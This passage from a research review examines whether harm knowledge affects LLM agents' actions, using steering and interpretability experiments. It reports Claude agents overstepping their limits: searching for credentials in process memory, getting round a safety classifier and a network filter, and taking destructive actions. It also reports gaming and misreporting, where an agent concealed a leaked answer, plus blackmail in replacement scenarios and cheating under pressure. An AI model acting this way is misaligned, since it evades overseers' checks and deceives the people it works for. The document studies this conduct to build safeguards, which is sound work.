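The neutral requests tested whether the direction is specific to harmful operations. Ablation hardly changed the four models' calls on these requests, but this is weak evidence of specificity because the models already fetched the page for 96–100% of them, which left almost no room for an increase. Mistral 7B rarely fetched anything, so its calls could increase. Ablation raised them on neutral requests but not on harmful ones, as if it had reduced a general reluctance to use the tool. The researchers conclude that the direction is not specific to harm. The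 neutral versions also differ from the originals in wording and in how practical the request is, so the direction may represent either of those differences.

This study suggests that harm knowledge has some effect on an agent's actions, but it does not show why that effect was too small to prevent the remaining harmful calls. Fetching a page is also milder than deleting a folder, although about three-quarters of the answers that followed such calls were harmful.

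### When the refusal signal reaches the tool call

The last column of the table shows the results of steering with a text-refusal direction, which the researchers computed from written refusals and compliant answers with no tool available. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal and harmfulness have separate directions in chat models, so this steering tests a tendency to decline rather than knowledge of harm. It prevented most of Mistral Nemo's calls and many of Hermes's, but it made Qwen2.5 call the tool more often. For the three inconclusive models, tool calls under the random control were at the top or bottom of their range, so no useful comparison was possible.

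Mistral Nemo wrote a refusal in 47% of the turns in which it fetched the page for a harmful request, so its words and actions looked disconnected. Yet strengthening the refusal signal by steering did prevent calls. The signal can therefore affect the model's actions, but it was ordinarily too weak to stop these calls or was outweighed by something else. The researchers chose each model's steering strength by exploration, so the effect may require a signal stronger than any that arises naturally. In *The Pain Axis*, for instance, steering along a pain direction made the model choose a purely harmful option, but insults that activated the same direction did not.

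The researchers also fine-tuned each model on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which involved a tool. The rate of harmful tool calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes and 62 in Mistral Nemo, and these models still made at least 95% of the harmless calls. Ranking the three models by the effect of steering gives the same order, but with only one training run each, the match could be a coincidence. If it holds up, a steering test, which takes little compute, could predict whether training a model to refuse in words will also change what it does. The same training made Granite and Mistral 7B stop using the tool.

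### Larger effects on executed actions

Other studies report bigger changes in what agents do, using directions chosen for their effect on behaviour. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) built a direction by weighting a model's activations by how often the model, or a compressed copy of it, proposed an unsafe tool call. This is closer to an action direction than to a harm direction. They tested it on 400 tasks in which tools ran in simulated environments. Steering towards unsafe calls raised the share of unsafe runs from 28.5% to 67.5% in Qwen3.5-9B, and steering away from them lowered it from 59.5% to 41.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. So steering can change executed actions as well as scored preferences, although some of their other interventions had no clear effect.

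Their shuffled-label control makes it harder to say what such a direction represents. In Llama 3.1 70B, a direction carried over from the smaller model raised unsafe proposals by 27.5 points, but a direction computed with shuffled labels raised them by 46.5. Random directions changed the rate by less than 2 points in the larger models, so a random control alone would have made the effect look specific to unsafe calls.

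In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) targeted harm more directly. They trained a probe to recognise harmful steps by agents that operate a computer through typed commands, and steered the agents at those steps. On average over three small models, steering reduced the share of harmful actions from 86% to 13%, while a prompt reminding the agent to be safe reduced it to 65%. With steering, the share of outputs that broke down into repetition or stopped mid-sentence also rose from 2% to 19%.

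Luo and colleagues' steering method is impressive as a safeguard, but it is weak evidence about harm knowledge. They picked the ten entries of the residual stream that mattered most to the probe, then shifted all ten by the same amount in the same direction, whether the probe associated a higher value with harm or with safety. They chose the direction by checking which made the agent behave more safely, and each time they set the amount using a language model's scores of the resulting actions. A vector found this way could stop an action without making the agent more aware of the harm.

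Changing one decision also does not guarantee a better outcome later in the task. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered models towards calling a tool, asking for missing information or declining. With the steering method that worked best on first decisions, Qwen3-8B chose correctly 42% of the time, slightly more often than with a prompt containing instructions. But after the user supplied the missing information, the steered model completed the call in only 16% of cases, compared with 24.5% with the prompt.

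### The same request in chat and in tool use

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and with tools available. Every model refused less often with tools. The refusal rate fell from 94% to 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 94% to 78% in Gemma 4 12B. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, showing the models the tools but telling them to answer in prose accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop.

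The models still represented the harm in tool use. A direction computed from conversations separated harmful from harmless tool-use requests with an AUC of 0.76–0.91, and a direction computed from tool use worked about as well in conversations. But the harm reading had to be higher for the models to refuse a request in tool use than in conversation.

This counts against unretrieved knowledge, but it is less clear whether it favours under-weighted or outweighed knowledge. In the model of the choice, the agent is evenly divided when *G* = *wk*, so the threshold is *k* = *G*/*w*, and either a smaller weight *w* or a stronger pull *G* would raise it. The steepness of the change from compliance to refusal could distinguish the two explanations, because it depends only on *w*. Rodríguez and colleagues found that refusal in tool use rose almost like a step as the harm reading increased. This suggests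 that the signal still has a large effect, and that the knowledge is outweighed because the tools and the instruction to use them add to the pull towards acting.

Two things weaken that inference. In conversation the models refused nearly everything, so the curve there is too flat to reveal the usual weight. The harm direction was also nearly aligned with the refusal direction wherever the researchers could measure both, so the reading may have partly measured the decision to refuse. If so, it would rise steeply with refusal regardless of the effect of harm. Steering each version of the request by the same amount along a harm direction separate from refusal would measure *w* directly.

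## Steering Claude before destructive actions

Researchers who tested open-weight agents mostly wrote the scenarios themselves. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead started from real sessions, from training and from its staff's coding work, in which the model had taken excessive actions. The experiments, published in April 2026, used early versions of the model. Anthropic believes such actions are rarer and less severe in the final version.

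### An agent that searched for credentials

In one session, a user asked Claude to fix a bug and push a signed commit, which is a cryptographically signed change to shared code. Claude lacked the credentials to sign it and said so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" Claude then inspected the process that supervised it, searched the file system for access tokens, and read the source code that handled credentials. Finally, it tried to extract tokens from the supervising process's memory.

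Anthropic examined the session with a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when Claude first looked in /proc, the part of a Linux system that exposes the state of running programs, and grew stronger during the memory scan. A feature labelled "unsafe or risky code" was active intermittently and peaked when Claude suggested tools that dump a program's memory. The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions of the search included "longshot" and "risky". Verbalizers can invent details, but these descriptions were consistent with the features.

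So Claude had retrieved some knowledge of the risk. But representing an action as risky is different from representing it as forbidden, and neither tool gave clear evidence that Claude represented the search as wrong. Claude may have represented the danger of reading another program's memory without representing the fact that nobody had authorised it.

In another session, a safety classifier stopped Claude from writing a script with a flag that skips permission checks. Claude agreed with the block, then planned a version in which the user would add the flag at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected that Claude was getting round a check, not that it believed doing so was wrong. The classifier blocked the workaround too, and Claude then wrote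 a clean script.

Features related to finishing the task were also active during the credential search. Features for persisting after failure, trying a fallback method and changing approach responded to each error. A feature that responds to words such as "jackpot" grew stronger as the search made progress. Anthropic speculates that Claude's desire to accomplish the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk.

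This is the outweighed explanation, and the readings are compatible with it. But they don't show how much either group of features affected the next command, and the activity levels of two features can't be compared directly. Researchers could test the explanation by lowering the persistence features to see whether the search stops, or by finding sessions in which the same level of risk activity made Claude hold back. Anthropic doesn't describe either test for this session, but it did steer the risk feature.

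### Raising and lowering the risk feature

Raising the "unsafe and risky code" feature strongly suppressed the credential search. Claude often stopped, called the task unsafe and declined to continue. *Section 4b*, an outside summary that estimates values from Anthropic's charts, reports that the search rate fell from about 90% to nearly zero while refusals rose to 100%. Anthropic reports that this suppression appeared at steering strengths well below those that made the output incoherent.

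Lowering the feature also reduced the search, but without refusals. Claude did not consider looking in /proc and worked on the task by ordinary means.

The first result shows that this feature could affect Claude's actions. The second conflicts with the simple model in which a harm signal only holds the agent back. In that model, weakening the signal should make the search more likely. The rate had little room to rise above 90%, but the model cannot explain why it fell. The feature must do something besides discourage the search, so lowering it does not isolate the effect of removing harm knowledge.

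For the same reason, the result does not support the speculation that Claude's goals outweighed the risk. However, Claude may have had another representation of the risk that did hold it back.

### Two roles for one feature

Anthropic proposes that such features represent both the content of a forbidden action and a negative connotation. Strengthening a feature slightly makes the idea of the action more salient, so the model is more likely to act on it. Strengthening it a lot engages what the researchers call a guilt or refusal circuit, which can override the action. In some other settings, moderate strengthening did raise the rate of misconduct, and refusal took over at higher strengths.

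Adding a threshold to the earlier formula for the action margin shows how one mechanism could produce both patterns:

*m* = *G* + *bk* − *w* max(0, *k* − *t*)

Here *k* is the feature's strength, *b* is how much each unit of strength brings the action to mind, and *t* is the strength at which the aversion begins. Suppose *G* = −2, *b* = 2 and *w* = 5, and the feature's usual strength is 1. The table shows the chance of the harmful action.

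| Threshold *t* | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 (usual) | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 27% |

With the lower threshold, a change in either direction prevents most of the harmful actions, as in the credential search. With the higher threshold, a moderate increase makes the action more common and a larger one suppresses it. This account is flexible enough to fit almost any curve after the fact, so it would be more convincing if researchers could predict the threshold for a new session before steering.

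Anthropic offers one independent piece of evidence for the negative connotation, a comparison of the feature's direction with emotion vectors, which are directions that represent concepts such as anger or calm. The ten most similar vectors all represented negative, high-intensity emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Those three each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature. This is well above chance, since two random directions in a residual stream as wide as Qwen3-32B's typically have a similarity of about 0.014 in size, but each vector accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. Vectors for similar emotions also resemble one another, so the ten matches are not ten separate pieces of evidence.

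Alternatively, the steering may have made Claude misread the request. Anthropic added the feature at every token, including those of the user's message, so Claude may have treated the whole session as malicious and refused it as it had learned to refuse other malicious requests. This would explain why it declined the task even though fixing a bug and signing a commit are harmless. An agent that recognised the specific danger of the memory scan could have abandoned the scan, fixed the bug and told the user that it could not sign.

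The two explanations are compatible, since an aversion could work through learned refusals. Steering only from the decision token onwards would help distinguish them, as would steering by the same amount in a session where the user asks Claude to inspect the memory of a program the user owns. If Claude refuses there too, the feature is producing general suspicion.

The refusals may also require a stronger signal than Claude ever produces without steering. Anthropic gives its steering doses as fractions of the residual stream's length, which does not rule this out. In the original session, the feature peaked just as Claude suggested the memory tools, and Claude went ahead, so the natural peak was evidently too weak to cause a refusal. The steering may therefore show what an exceptionally strong signal would do without explaining why the ordinary one had so little effect.

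An experimenter could test the effect of the negative connotation by removing the part of the feature that lies along the negative emotion vectors and steering with the rest. If the refusals disappeared but lowering the feature still prevented the search, that would be good evidence that the feature has two separable roles.

### Emotions, personas and the decision to pause

After the single-session credential search, Anthropic also ran a broader test on destructive actions, meaning hard-to-reverse operations that the user had not adequately authorised or had explicitly ruled out. Examples include deleting files nobody asked Claude to delete, overwriting another developer's work, and changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. The researchers used the cut coding sessions described earlier.

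The researchers tried many emotion vectors, persona vectors and sparse autoencoder features. They found each emotion vector by contrasting the model's activations on stories whose characters feel different emotions. Persona vectors represent character traits. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, an automated pipeline writes prompts that elicit opposite behaviours, and the vector is the difference in activations between responses that show the trait and responses that do not.

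Three groups of vectors had reliable effects. The figures are estimates that *Section 4b* takes from the chart, in percentage points.

| Vectors | Examples | Thinking before acting | Destructive tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | peaceful, relaxed | less | about +4 |
| Negative emotions | frustration, paranoia | more | about −5 to −6 |
| Rigorous personas | perfectionist, cautious, analytical | more | about −5 to −6 |

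Each figure compares adding the vector with subtracting it, which makes the effects look larger than they are. If the two changes were equal and opposite, adding a positive-emotion vector would raise the rate by only about 2 points over an unsteered run. Testing many candidate vectors also produces some apparent successes by chance, but this is less of a concern when several related vectors have effects in the same direction.

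None of the three groups consists of risk features, although the panel included autoencoder features that the researchers expected to matter. This may be partly because of how they calculated the effects. In the first row of the threshold table, the rate of the harmful action falls from 50% to 12% when the feature is lowered by 1, and to 5% when it is raised by 1. Subtracting one rate from the other gives just 7 points, even though both interventions prevented most of the harm. A feature with two roles could easily look unimportant in a panel scored this way.

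Anthropic was somewhat surprised that positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions. It suggests an analogy with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act when in a negative mood. Positive vectors would then push the model to act at once, and negative ones to stop and think.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such analogies. It reviews Anthropic's earlier work on emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and argues that emotions in animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's vectors alter its output without doing so. A change in how often the model pauses is at least a little like a change in decision speed. But a simpler explanation is that stories about relaxed characters contain less careful deliberation, so a "relaxed" vector partly represents not deliberating.

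The same pattern appeared without steering. Anthropic compared the actions just before a destructive tool call with those just before a harmless pause to think in otherwise similar sessions. On average, positive emotion vectors were more active before the destructive calls, and negative emotion and rigour vectors were less active. *Section 4b* estimates that the gap for positive emotions grew from about 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations over the five actions before the call.

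This makes it more likely that the steering acted on something that matters in ordinary sessions. However, in the comparison sessions Claude both avoided harm and paused to think, so the vectors may predict whether Claude pauses without carrying any information about harm. Comparing destructive calls with harmless calls that Claude made without pausing would separate harm from pausing.

### Whether pausing retrieves knowledge of the risk

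Anthropic found that Claude was generally less likely to take destructive actions when it first deliberated in a private reasoning block. Anthropic suggests that deliberation makes the risks more salient, and reports that the internal representations that mattered most were those that encouraged or suppressed this deliberation.

If so, an agent can know about a risk but not recall it unless it pauses. Suppose Claude takes the destructive action in 50% of continuations without a pause and 10% of those with one. If it pauses 40% of the time, the overall rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. A vector that raises pausing to 50% lowers the rate to 30%. The vector supplies no information about the risk, so whatever prevents the extra harm must come from the session or from what the model already knows. In the backup example, the agent might recall the line in the configuration file only when it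 stops to plan.

This interpretation fits the steering results well. Steering with a "perfectionist" vector made destructive actions less common, even though the vector has no obvious connection with deleted files or live databases. It is hard to see how the vector could have added the missing fact, but the increase in deliberation could plausibly explain the effect.

But the vectors may also act directly. Steering towards "cautious" could make Claude value a destructive command less even if it never paused. An experimenter could estimate this direct effect by preventing any private reasoning and steering again. If destructive actions fell by the same amount, the pause would not be the cause. The experimenter could also compare the actual decrease with the decrease expected from the extra pauses, as in the calculation above.

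Besides retrieving knowledge, deliberation might lead Claude to think of a safer command, notice that it needs permission, or give more weight to a danger it had already represented. In the simple model of the choice, the action becomes less likely when retrieval raises *k*, greater weight raises *w*, or a safer way to finish the task lowers *G*.

The credential search is evidence that Claude can retrieve knowledge of risk without pausing, since risk features were active throughout the search and the verbalizer described the danger. In another session, Claude had to delete some files as part of a code change but lacked the deletion tool because of a bug. As it considered emptying the files instead, a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active, but Claude still went ahead. Emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, so the feature's activation does not prove that any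 harm occurred.

An AI agent can even use deliberation to misbehave. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude was told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. Claude wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident, but features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. Claude then submitted the leaked value without disclosing its source, and reasoned about how wide to make its confidence interval so that the answer would not look suspicious. A pause might have prevented the accident, which looks like a failure to foresee a problem, but a reminder to think would probably not have prevented the concealment, because Claude was already reasoning about how to conceal what it had done.

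The most informative test would combine a pause for private reasoning with an intervention on the risk signal. The experimenter would measure the signal just before the reasoning and again just before the command. If it rises from its level in harmless sessions to its usual level in harmful ones, the pause has retrieved the signal. The experimenter would then reset the signal to its level in harmless sessions during and after the reasoning. If this cancels the benefit of pausing, the retrieved signal was responsible for that benefit. Because risk features can have two roles, the direction used to measure and reset the signal would first have to pass the checks for a genuine harm signal.

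In a second set of continuations, Claude should pause for just as long but think about something irrelevant, such as the output format. If this prevents as many destructive actions as thinking about the consequences does, the pause itself explains the effect, perhaps because it interrupts a run of rapid commands.

### Calmness and blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) tested similar vectors on a different kind of harm. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced. The emails revealed that the executive responsible for replacing it was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. Across a set of such scenarios, the model used blackmail 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised that rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it.

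In the coding results, however, "peaceful" and "relaxed" led to more harm, so making a model calmer is not a dependable way to make it safer. The two harms may have different causes. The assistant in the blackmail scenario considers its options under a threat, so a calm vector may weaken its motive for harm. In a coding session with no such threat, a relaxed vector may mainly remove the hesitation that would have led Claude to notice a risk. In the terms used here, the first effect would lower *G* and the second would lower *k*, though neither study tested this. Anthropic also found that reducing the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, which fits the second effect.

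The "anger" vector produced a curve like the one for risk features, but for a different reason. Moderate steering increased blackmail. At high strengths, the blackmail rate fell because Claude told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. The disclosure was also harmful, so counting only blackmail would have made the result look like an improvement.

Steering Claude towards "desperate" increased cheating on coding tasks it could not complete honestly, and its visible reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical as it cheated. An agent's calm explanation is therefore little evidence that pressure did not affect its choice.

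*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports a similar effect in another model. Along a "desperate versus calm" direction, steering towards calm lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to 13%, and steering towards desperation raised it to 80%. Adding or subtracting another direction that could be read from the activations barely changed the rate. Ablating that direction eliminated blackmail, but only because the model began to produce gibberish. Steering towards calm at double strength eliminated blackmail and left most outputs coherent, whereas random directions of the same size made the model incoherent. The author estimates a probability of about 80% that the steering effect is real.

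### What changed with Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic published a more careful measurement of destructive actions in Claude Mythos 5. It again cut off real coding sessions before a destructive action, but now let each model take up to eight more actions in a simulated copy of the environment. In preliminary tests, fewer than 2% of runs had their first destructive command after the eighth action.

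A model acts destructively more often when it continues its own sessions, because those sessions were selected for its failures. To correct for this bias, Anthropic used sessions from several Claude models and averaged the results. The bias affects steered and unsteered runs of the same session alike, so it matters less for the direction of a steering effect than for the rate of destructive actions without steering.

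Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively, and both were more likely to do so than Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's destructive actions tended to have a larger impact than Mythos Preview's, for example by changing a shared database instead of local code. The behaviour was rare in ordinary use, where Anthropic flagged 1–2% of sessions.

Readings of the model's internals again suggested that it had some awareness of breaking rules. In one test, the instructions forbade direct internet access, and the environment rejected Claude's first attempt to fetch a page. Claude wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then split the web address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to translate the model's activations into text, and the translation described a trick to bypass the filter. Anthropic warns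 that these translations can be wrong, and that on their own they show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it acts on that concept.

The steering experiments in the Mythos 5 assessment concern the model's representation of being graded or evaluated, not of the risk of a destructive action. Anthropic steered at every layer with three related vectors to weaken the model's awareness of graders, at a strength low enough to leave output quality almost unchanged. This mainly changed style, such as how often Claude presented minor decisions as judgement calls or announced that it had followed instructions. The researchers saw no egregious increase in misconduct. They also included an irrelevant control vector, computed from a sentence about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. A similar control would have made the earlier result for the "unsafe and risky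 code" feature easier to interpret.

The Mythos 5 readings resemble those from Mythos Preview, but there is no matching test of whether a stronger risk signal would have stopped the destructive actions. The earlier steering result may not carry over, because Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed during the later stages of training. The same feature could therefore have a different effect in Mythos 5, or even in the final version of Mythos Preview.

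## How steering can change an action for other reasons

Claude stopped searching for credentials when Anthropic strengthened a risk feature, but adding any vector to the residual stream changes the input to every later layer. Part of the change in behaviour may therefore be an off-target effect, which is an effect the intervention has by some route other than the concept the experimenter meant to alter. Such an effect can stop an agent from deleting something even if the agent is no more aware of the harm than before.

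### Any push of the same size

Most current language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it, so adding a vector weakens everything else in the stream. If the vector is at right angles to the stream and 0.6 times as long, the original content falls to 1/√(1 + 0.6²), or 86%, of its former strength. If the vector is twice as long as the stream, the content falls to 45%. Steering therefore weakens the agent's representations of the operator's instruction and the configuration file, whatever the vector represents.

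Random steering vectors can also change how often an agent acts, even if they favour neither option on average. Suppose the action margin is 2, so the agent deletes the folder 88% of the time, and random vectors shift the margin by 3, half of them up and half down. The deletion rate becomes 99% after an upward shift and 27% after a downward one, for an average of 63%. Random steering would therefore prevent more than a quarter of the deletions, even though the average margin stayed the same. If the action is rare, the same shifts make it more common. With a margin of −5, they raise the average rate from 0.7% to 6%.

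*The Pain Axis* directly measured this problem. The researchers had a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B choose between two buttons while they steered it with a pain vector, random vectors of the same length, or vectors for fear and sadness. Across four pairs of buttons, the model made the harmful choice in 8–19% of trials when steered with random vectors, compared with 0–1.5% without steering. The table gives some of these results, along with results for two other choices.

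| Option counted | Alternative | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos | Do nothing | 75% | 59% | 3% | 13% | 0% |
| Delete the user's photos | Turn on a lamp | 83% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 0% |
| Delete the user's photos | Delete the user's spam | 94% | 61% | 16% | 19% | 0% |
| Obey a harmful request | Decline it | 60% | 58% | 34% | 41% | 9% |
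| Answer with little effort | Answer thoroughly | 15% | 5% | 14% | 10% | 3% |

When the model could delete the photos or turn on a lamp, the pain vector clearly had more effect than random vectors, and the sadness vector had very little. For harmful requests, random vectors had more than half the pain vector's effect, and the sadness vector had almost as much effect as the pain vector. An experimenter who tested only one pair of options could therefore reach very different conclusions about how specific the pain vector was, depending on which pair they chose.

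The researchers also tested 100 more random directions to see how often one would match the pain vector. If *n* of them do at least as well, the chance of the pain vector ranking that high at random is about (*n* + 1)/101. In each of four comparisons without a promise of relief, at most 5 did at least as well, so the chance was 6% or less. Across five buttons that caused harm but promised to relieve the model's pain, 22 did, so the chance was 23%. Averaging a few random directions would have hidden how often a single one could match the pain vector.

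The random control also showed that whether the 32B model pressed a harmful relief button again depended mostly on whether any steering was still active. The 32B model and a 72B one pressed the same button again in 24–72% of trials when the first press switched the pain vector off, and in 88–97% when it secretly did nothing. This gap looks like continued attempts to escape pain, but in the 32B model it was 58 percentage points with the pain vector and 52 with random vectors.

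Even when steering changes a model's choices much more than random steering does, the reason may not be the one the experimenter has in mind. The researchers asked the steered model which button would be better to press and which would be worse. On 52% of prompts it named the harmful button both times, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. Steering had made the model name the harmful button regardless of the question, so its choices do not show that it preferred harm. Its accuracy on factual questions was unchanged, so a test of general ability would not have detected this problem.

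### Vectors with an unrelated meaning

Random vectors may be too weak a comparison. Activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along most others, and a random vector is spread across all of them. The difference between the activations for two real sentences probably lies more along directions that later layers use. In the tool-use studies described earlier, a direction computed from shuffled labels had a large effect, but random directions did not.

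The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team found a similar effect in the open-weight model GLM-5 while replicating Anthropic's method of suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. The team used a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail. Smith describes the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary. The team derived some steering vectors from pairs of texts that contrasted a test with real use, and control vectors from pairs unrelated to testing, such as one sentence about putting a book on the top shelf and another about the bottom shelf.

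The shelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector built to suppress test awareness. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf", but when steered towards "top shelf" it often stated that it was being tested, and it did not blackmail anyone. The team had checked the model's performance in mathematics and tool use to make sure steering had not seriously damaged it.

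Unrelated vectors can be useful controls even if they are not neutral, though Smith concludes that their lack of neutrality makes them poor baselines. The shelf vector shows how much effect a vector of that kind can have without the intended meaning, and for GLM-5 its effect was as large as the intended vector's. A better response is to use many unrelated vectors and compare the intended vector's effect with the whole range of theirs.

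The shelf result also fits the hypothesis the team was testing. If steering towards "top shelf" made the model more suspicious of a test, and that suspicion prevented blackmail, then test awareness did affect the model's behaviour. The team still believes that Anthropic's experiments probably show models behaving differently when they are tested. An unrelated vector could likewise raise the harm signal in later layers, so experimenters should measure that signal after the steered layer in the control runs too. If the controls prevent deletions only when the signal rises, they support the harm explanation.

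Anthropic found a clearer difference between intended and random vectors in Claude. According to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one test-awareness vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random controls had much smaller effects. But the other test-awareness vectors also had much smaller effects. Comparing the most effective of several vectors with an average random one exaggerates the difference. If the experimenter tries five harm vectors and keeps the best, each comparison should use the best of five control vectors.

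### One vector at several sizes

Interpreting a dose normally means assuming that a larger amount of a vector adds more of the same concept. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples in common language models. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four sizes, and each size produced only its own task. One of the tasks was to write in a negative tone.

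Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered a model towards a different task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated third task. A harm vector is likewise always added to a stream that contains other signals. If a session already has a strong signal for urgency, adding a harm vector may not produce an agent that represents both harm and urgency.

One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to have several effects, whereas a harm direction is usually a difference between average activations. He replies that averages of activations are odd too, and that nobody has defined a natural vector in a way that excludes his examples. The objection still limits what we can conclude about the backup, because his vectors prove only that a model can process one direction in very different ways at different sizes. An ordinary harm direction may not behave this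 way.

The pain vector is some evidence that averaged directions can have the same problem. At half the usual dose, most of the model's choices stayed close to the unsteered ones. At 1.5 times the usual dose, the result reversed depending on which button was listed first, so a button's position mattered more than its consequences. The risk features in Claude may be another case, because they may both suggest an action and discourage it.

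Suppose that, in the backup session, a small dose makes the agent look for a second copy, a medium dose makes it refuse the task, and a large dose makes it write about guilt. All three prevent the deletion, but in different ways, so the slope of a single curve fitted to them would not measure the effect of harm knowledge.

### Changes in refusal and other related behaviour

Steering with a harm vector can also change an action by triggering behaviour that training has linked to harm, especially refusal. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built the *SteeringControl* benchmark to measure such links. They steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to change harmful output, bias or hallucination, then tested ten behaviours they had not tried to change, including flattery and moral judgement.

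The benchmark scores success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

(*y*′ − *y*)/(1 − *y*)

Here *y* is the original score and *y*′ is the score after steering, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. A separate measure, entanglement, is how much the other behaviours shift. Siu and colleagues found that both depended on the combination of model, method and target, and that some combinations caused severe side effects. A vector that altered only the intended behaviour in one model may therefore need retesting in another.

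Steering can also have side effects that appear only under unusual conditions, such as a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* divides specificity into three parts. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour, and robust specificity means that it still preserves that related behaviour under unusual conditions.

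They steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to make a prop knife for a play. They included refusals of harmful requests in the training examples so that the vector would preserve those refusals. The table shows the results for vectors computed as a difference of means. The safety score is 100% when a classifier finds none of the answers harmful.

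| Model | Safety on harmful requests | Change after steering | Safety with a jailbreak | Change after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 97% | −4 points | 55% | −28 points |
| Qwen 7B | 88% | −2 points | 60% | −16 points |
| Llama 3B | 95% | −8 points | 92% | −15 points |
| Gemma 2B | 92% | +4 points | 60% | −16 points |

All five methods tested lowered safety under jailbreaks in all four models, by 5 to 30 points. This was true even of the method that removed the part of the vector that overlapped with the refusal of harmful requests. Several of these vectors would have seemed specific in a test that used only plain requests.

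The backup agent is under pressure to finish its task, so the harm vector's side effects need testing under the same pressure. The vector might leave the agent's behaviour unchanged in calm conversations but make it refuse everything when the disk is nearly full.

Even vectors for style can affect safety. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a vector that made Qwen2.5 7B answer more briefly also raised the average success rate of attacks. Removing a single component from that vector gave the best balance between restoring safety and keeping answers short. This suggests that some off-target effects are separable from the intended one. An experimenter could do the same with the harm direction *d* and a refusal direction *r*, both of length one:

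*d*′ = *d* − (*d* · *r*)*r*

Steering along *d*′, rescaled to length one, no longer adds anything along *r* directly. Later layers may still turn the added vector into a refusal. That might be how the model normally responds to harm, so a refusal after this step is ambiguous.

### Two concepts in one vector

The examples used to build a vector may differ in a way the experimenter has not noticed. For example, researchers built a vector for Qwen3.6-27B by contrasting prompts stating that a script would check the answer with prompts stating that a person would rate it. Steering towards the script made the model more ruthless on several tests, which suggested that it behaves worse when it expects an automated grader.

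However, the prompts differed in both who evaluated the answer and what was rewarded. The script checked for correctness, while the person judged overall quality. A quick reanalysis separated these two differences by using all four combinations. Let M and H stand for a machine and a human evaluator, and C and Q for correctness and quality. Each pair of letters, such as MC, stands for the model's average state on prompts of that kind.

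evaluator = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]/2

criterion = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]/2

The two directions add up to MC − HQ, the original contrast. The reanalysis removed the component they shared and steered with what was left of each. One test measured how far the model satisfied a stated grading rule at the expense of a good answer. As the dose increased from −0.3 to +0.3, this measure rose from 5 to 32 with the original vector, from 8 to 30 with the evaluator part and from 11 to 16 with the criterion part. So the identity of the evaluator accounted for most of that effect. But in a scenario that tests whether a model will cause someone's death, both parts had large effects, raising the rate at which it did so from 32% to 74% and from 22% to 92%.

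Steering with a random vector also had a large effect in one scenario. The model leaked confidential information 94% of the time at a steering strength of −0.3 and 48% of the time at +0.3. Only one random direction was tested here, so the difference may be peculiar to it, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a single random control.

The sets of four sessions proposed earlier for the backup have the same design. They remove the separate effects of the configuration file and the folder list, but they don't remove a general signal that the folder named in the file is also the large one. That signal has nothing to do with harm, but it would appear in both harmful sessions and neither harmless one.

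Testing a rival concept can reveal that a vector mixes concepts in a way the experimenter had not thought of. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) scored every response for its use of two competing frameworks, whichever one the vector was meant to promote. The vectors were interchangeable, as the title states, but scoring only the intended framework could have made each one look successful. In the backup session, difficulty is an obvious rival to harm because a vector for "this will be hard to do" could also make the agent stop and ask.

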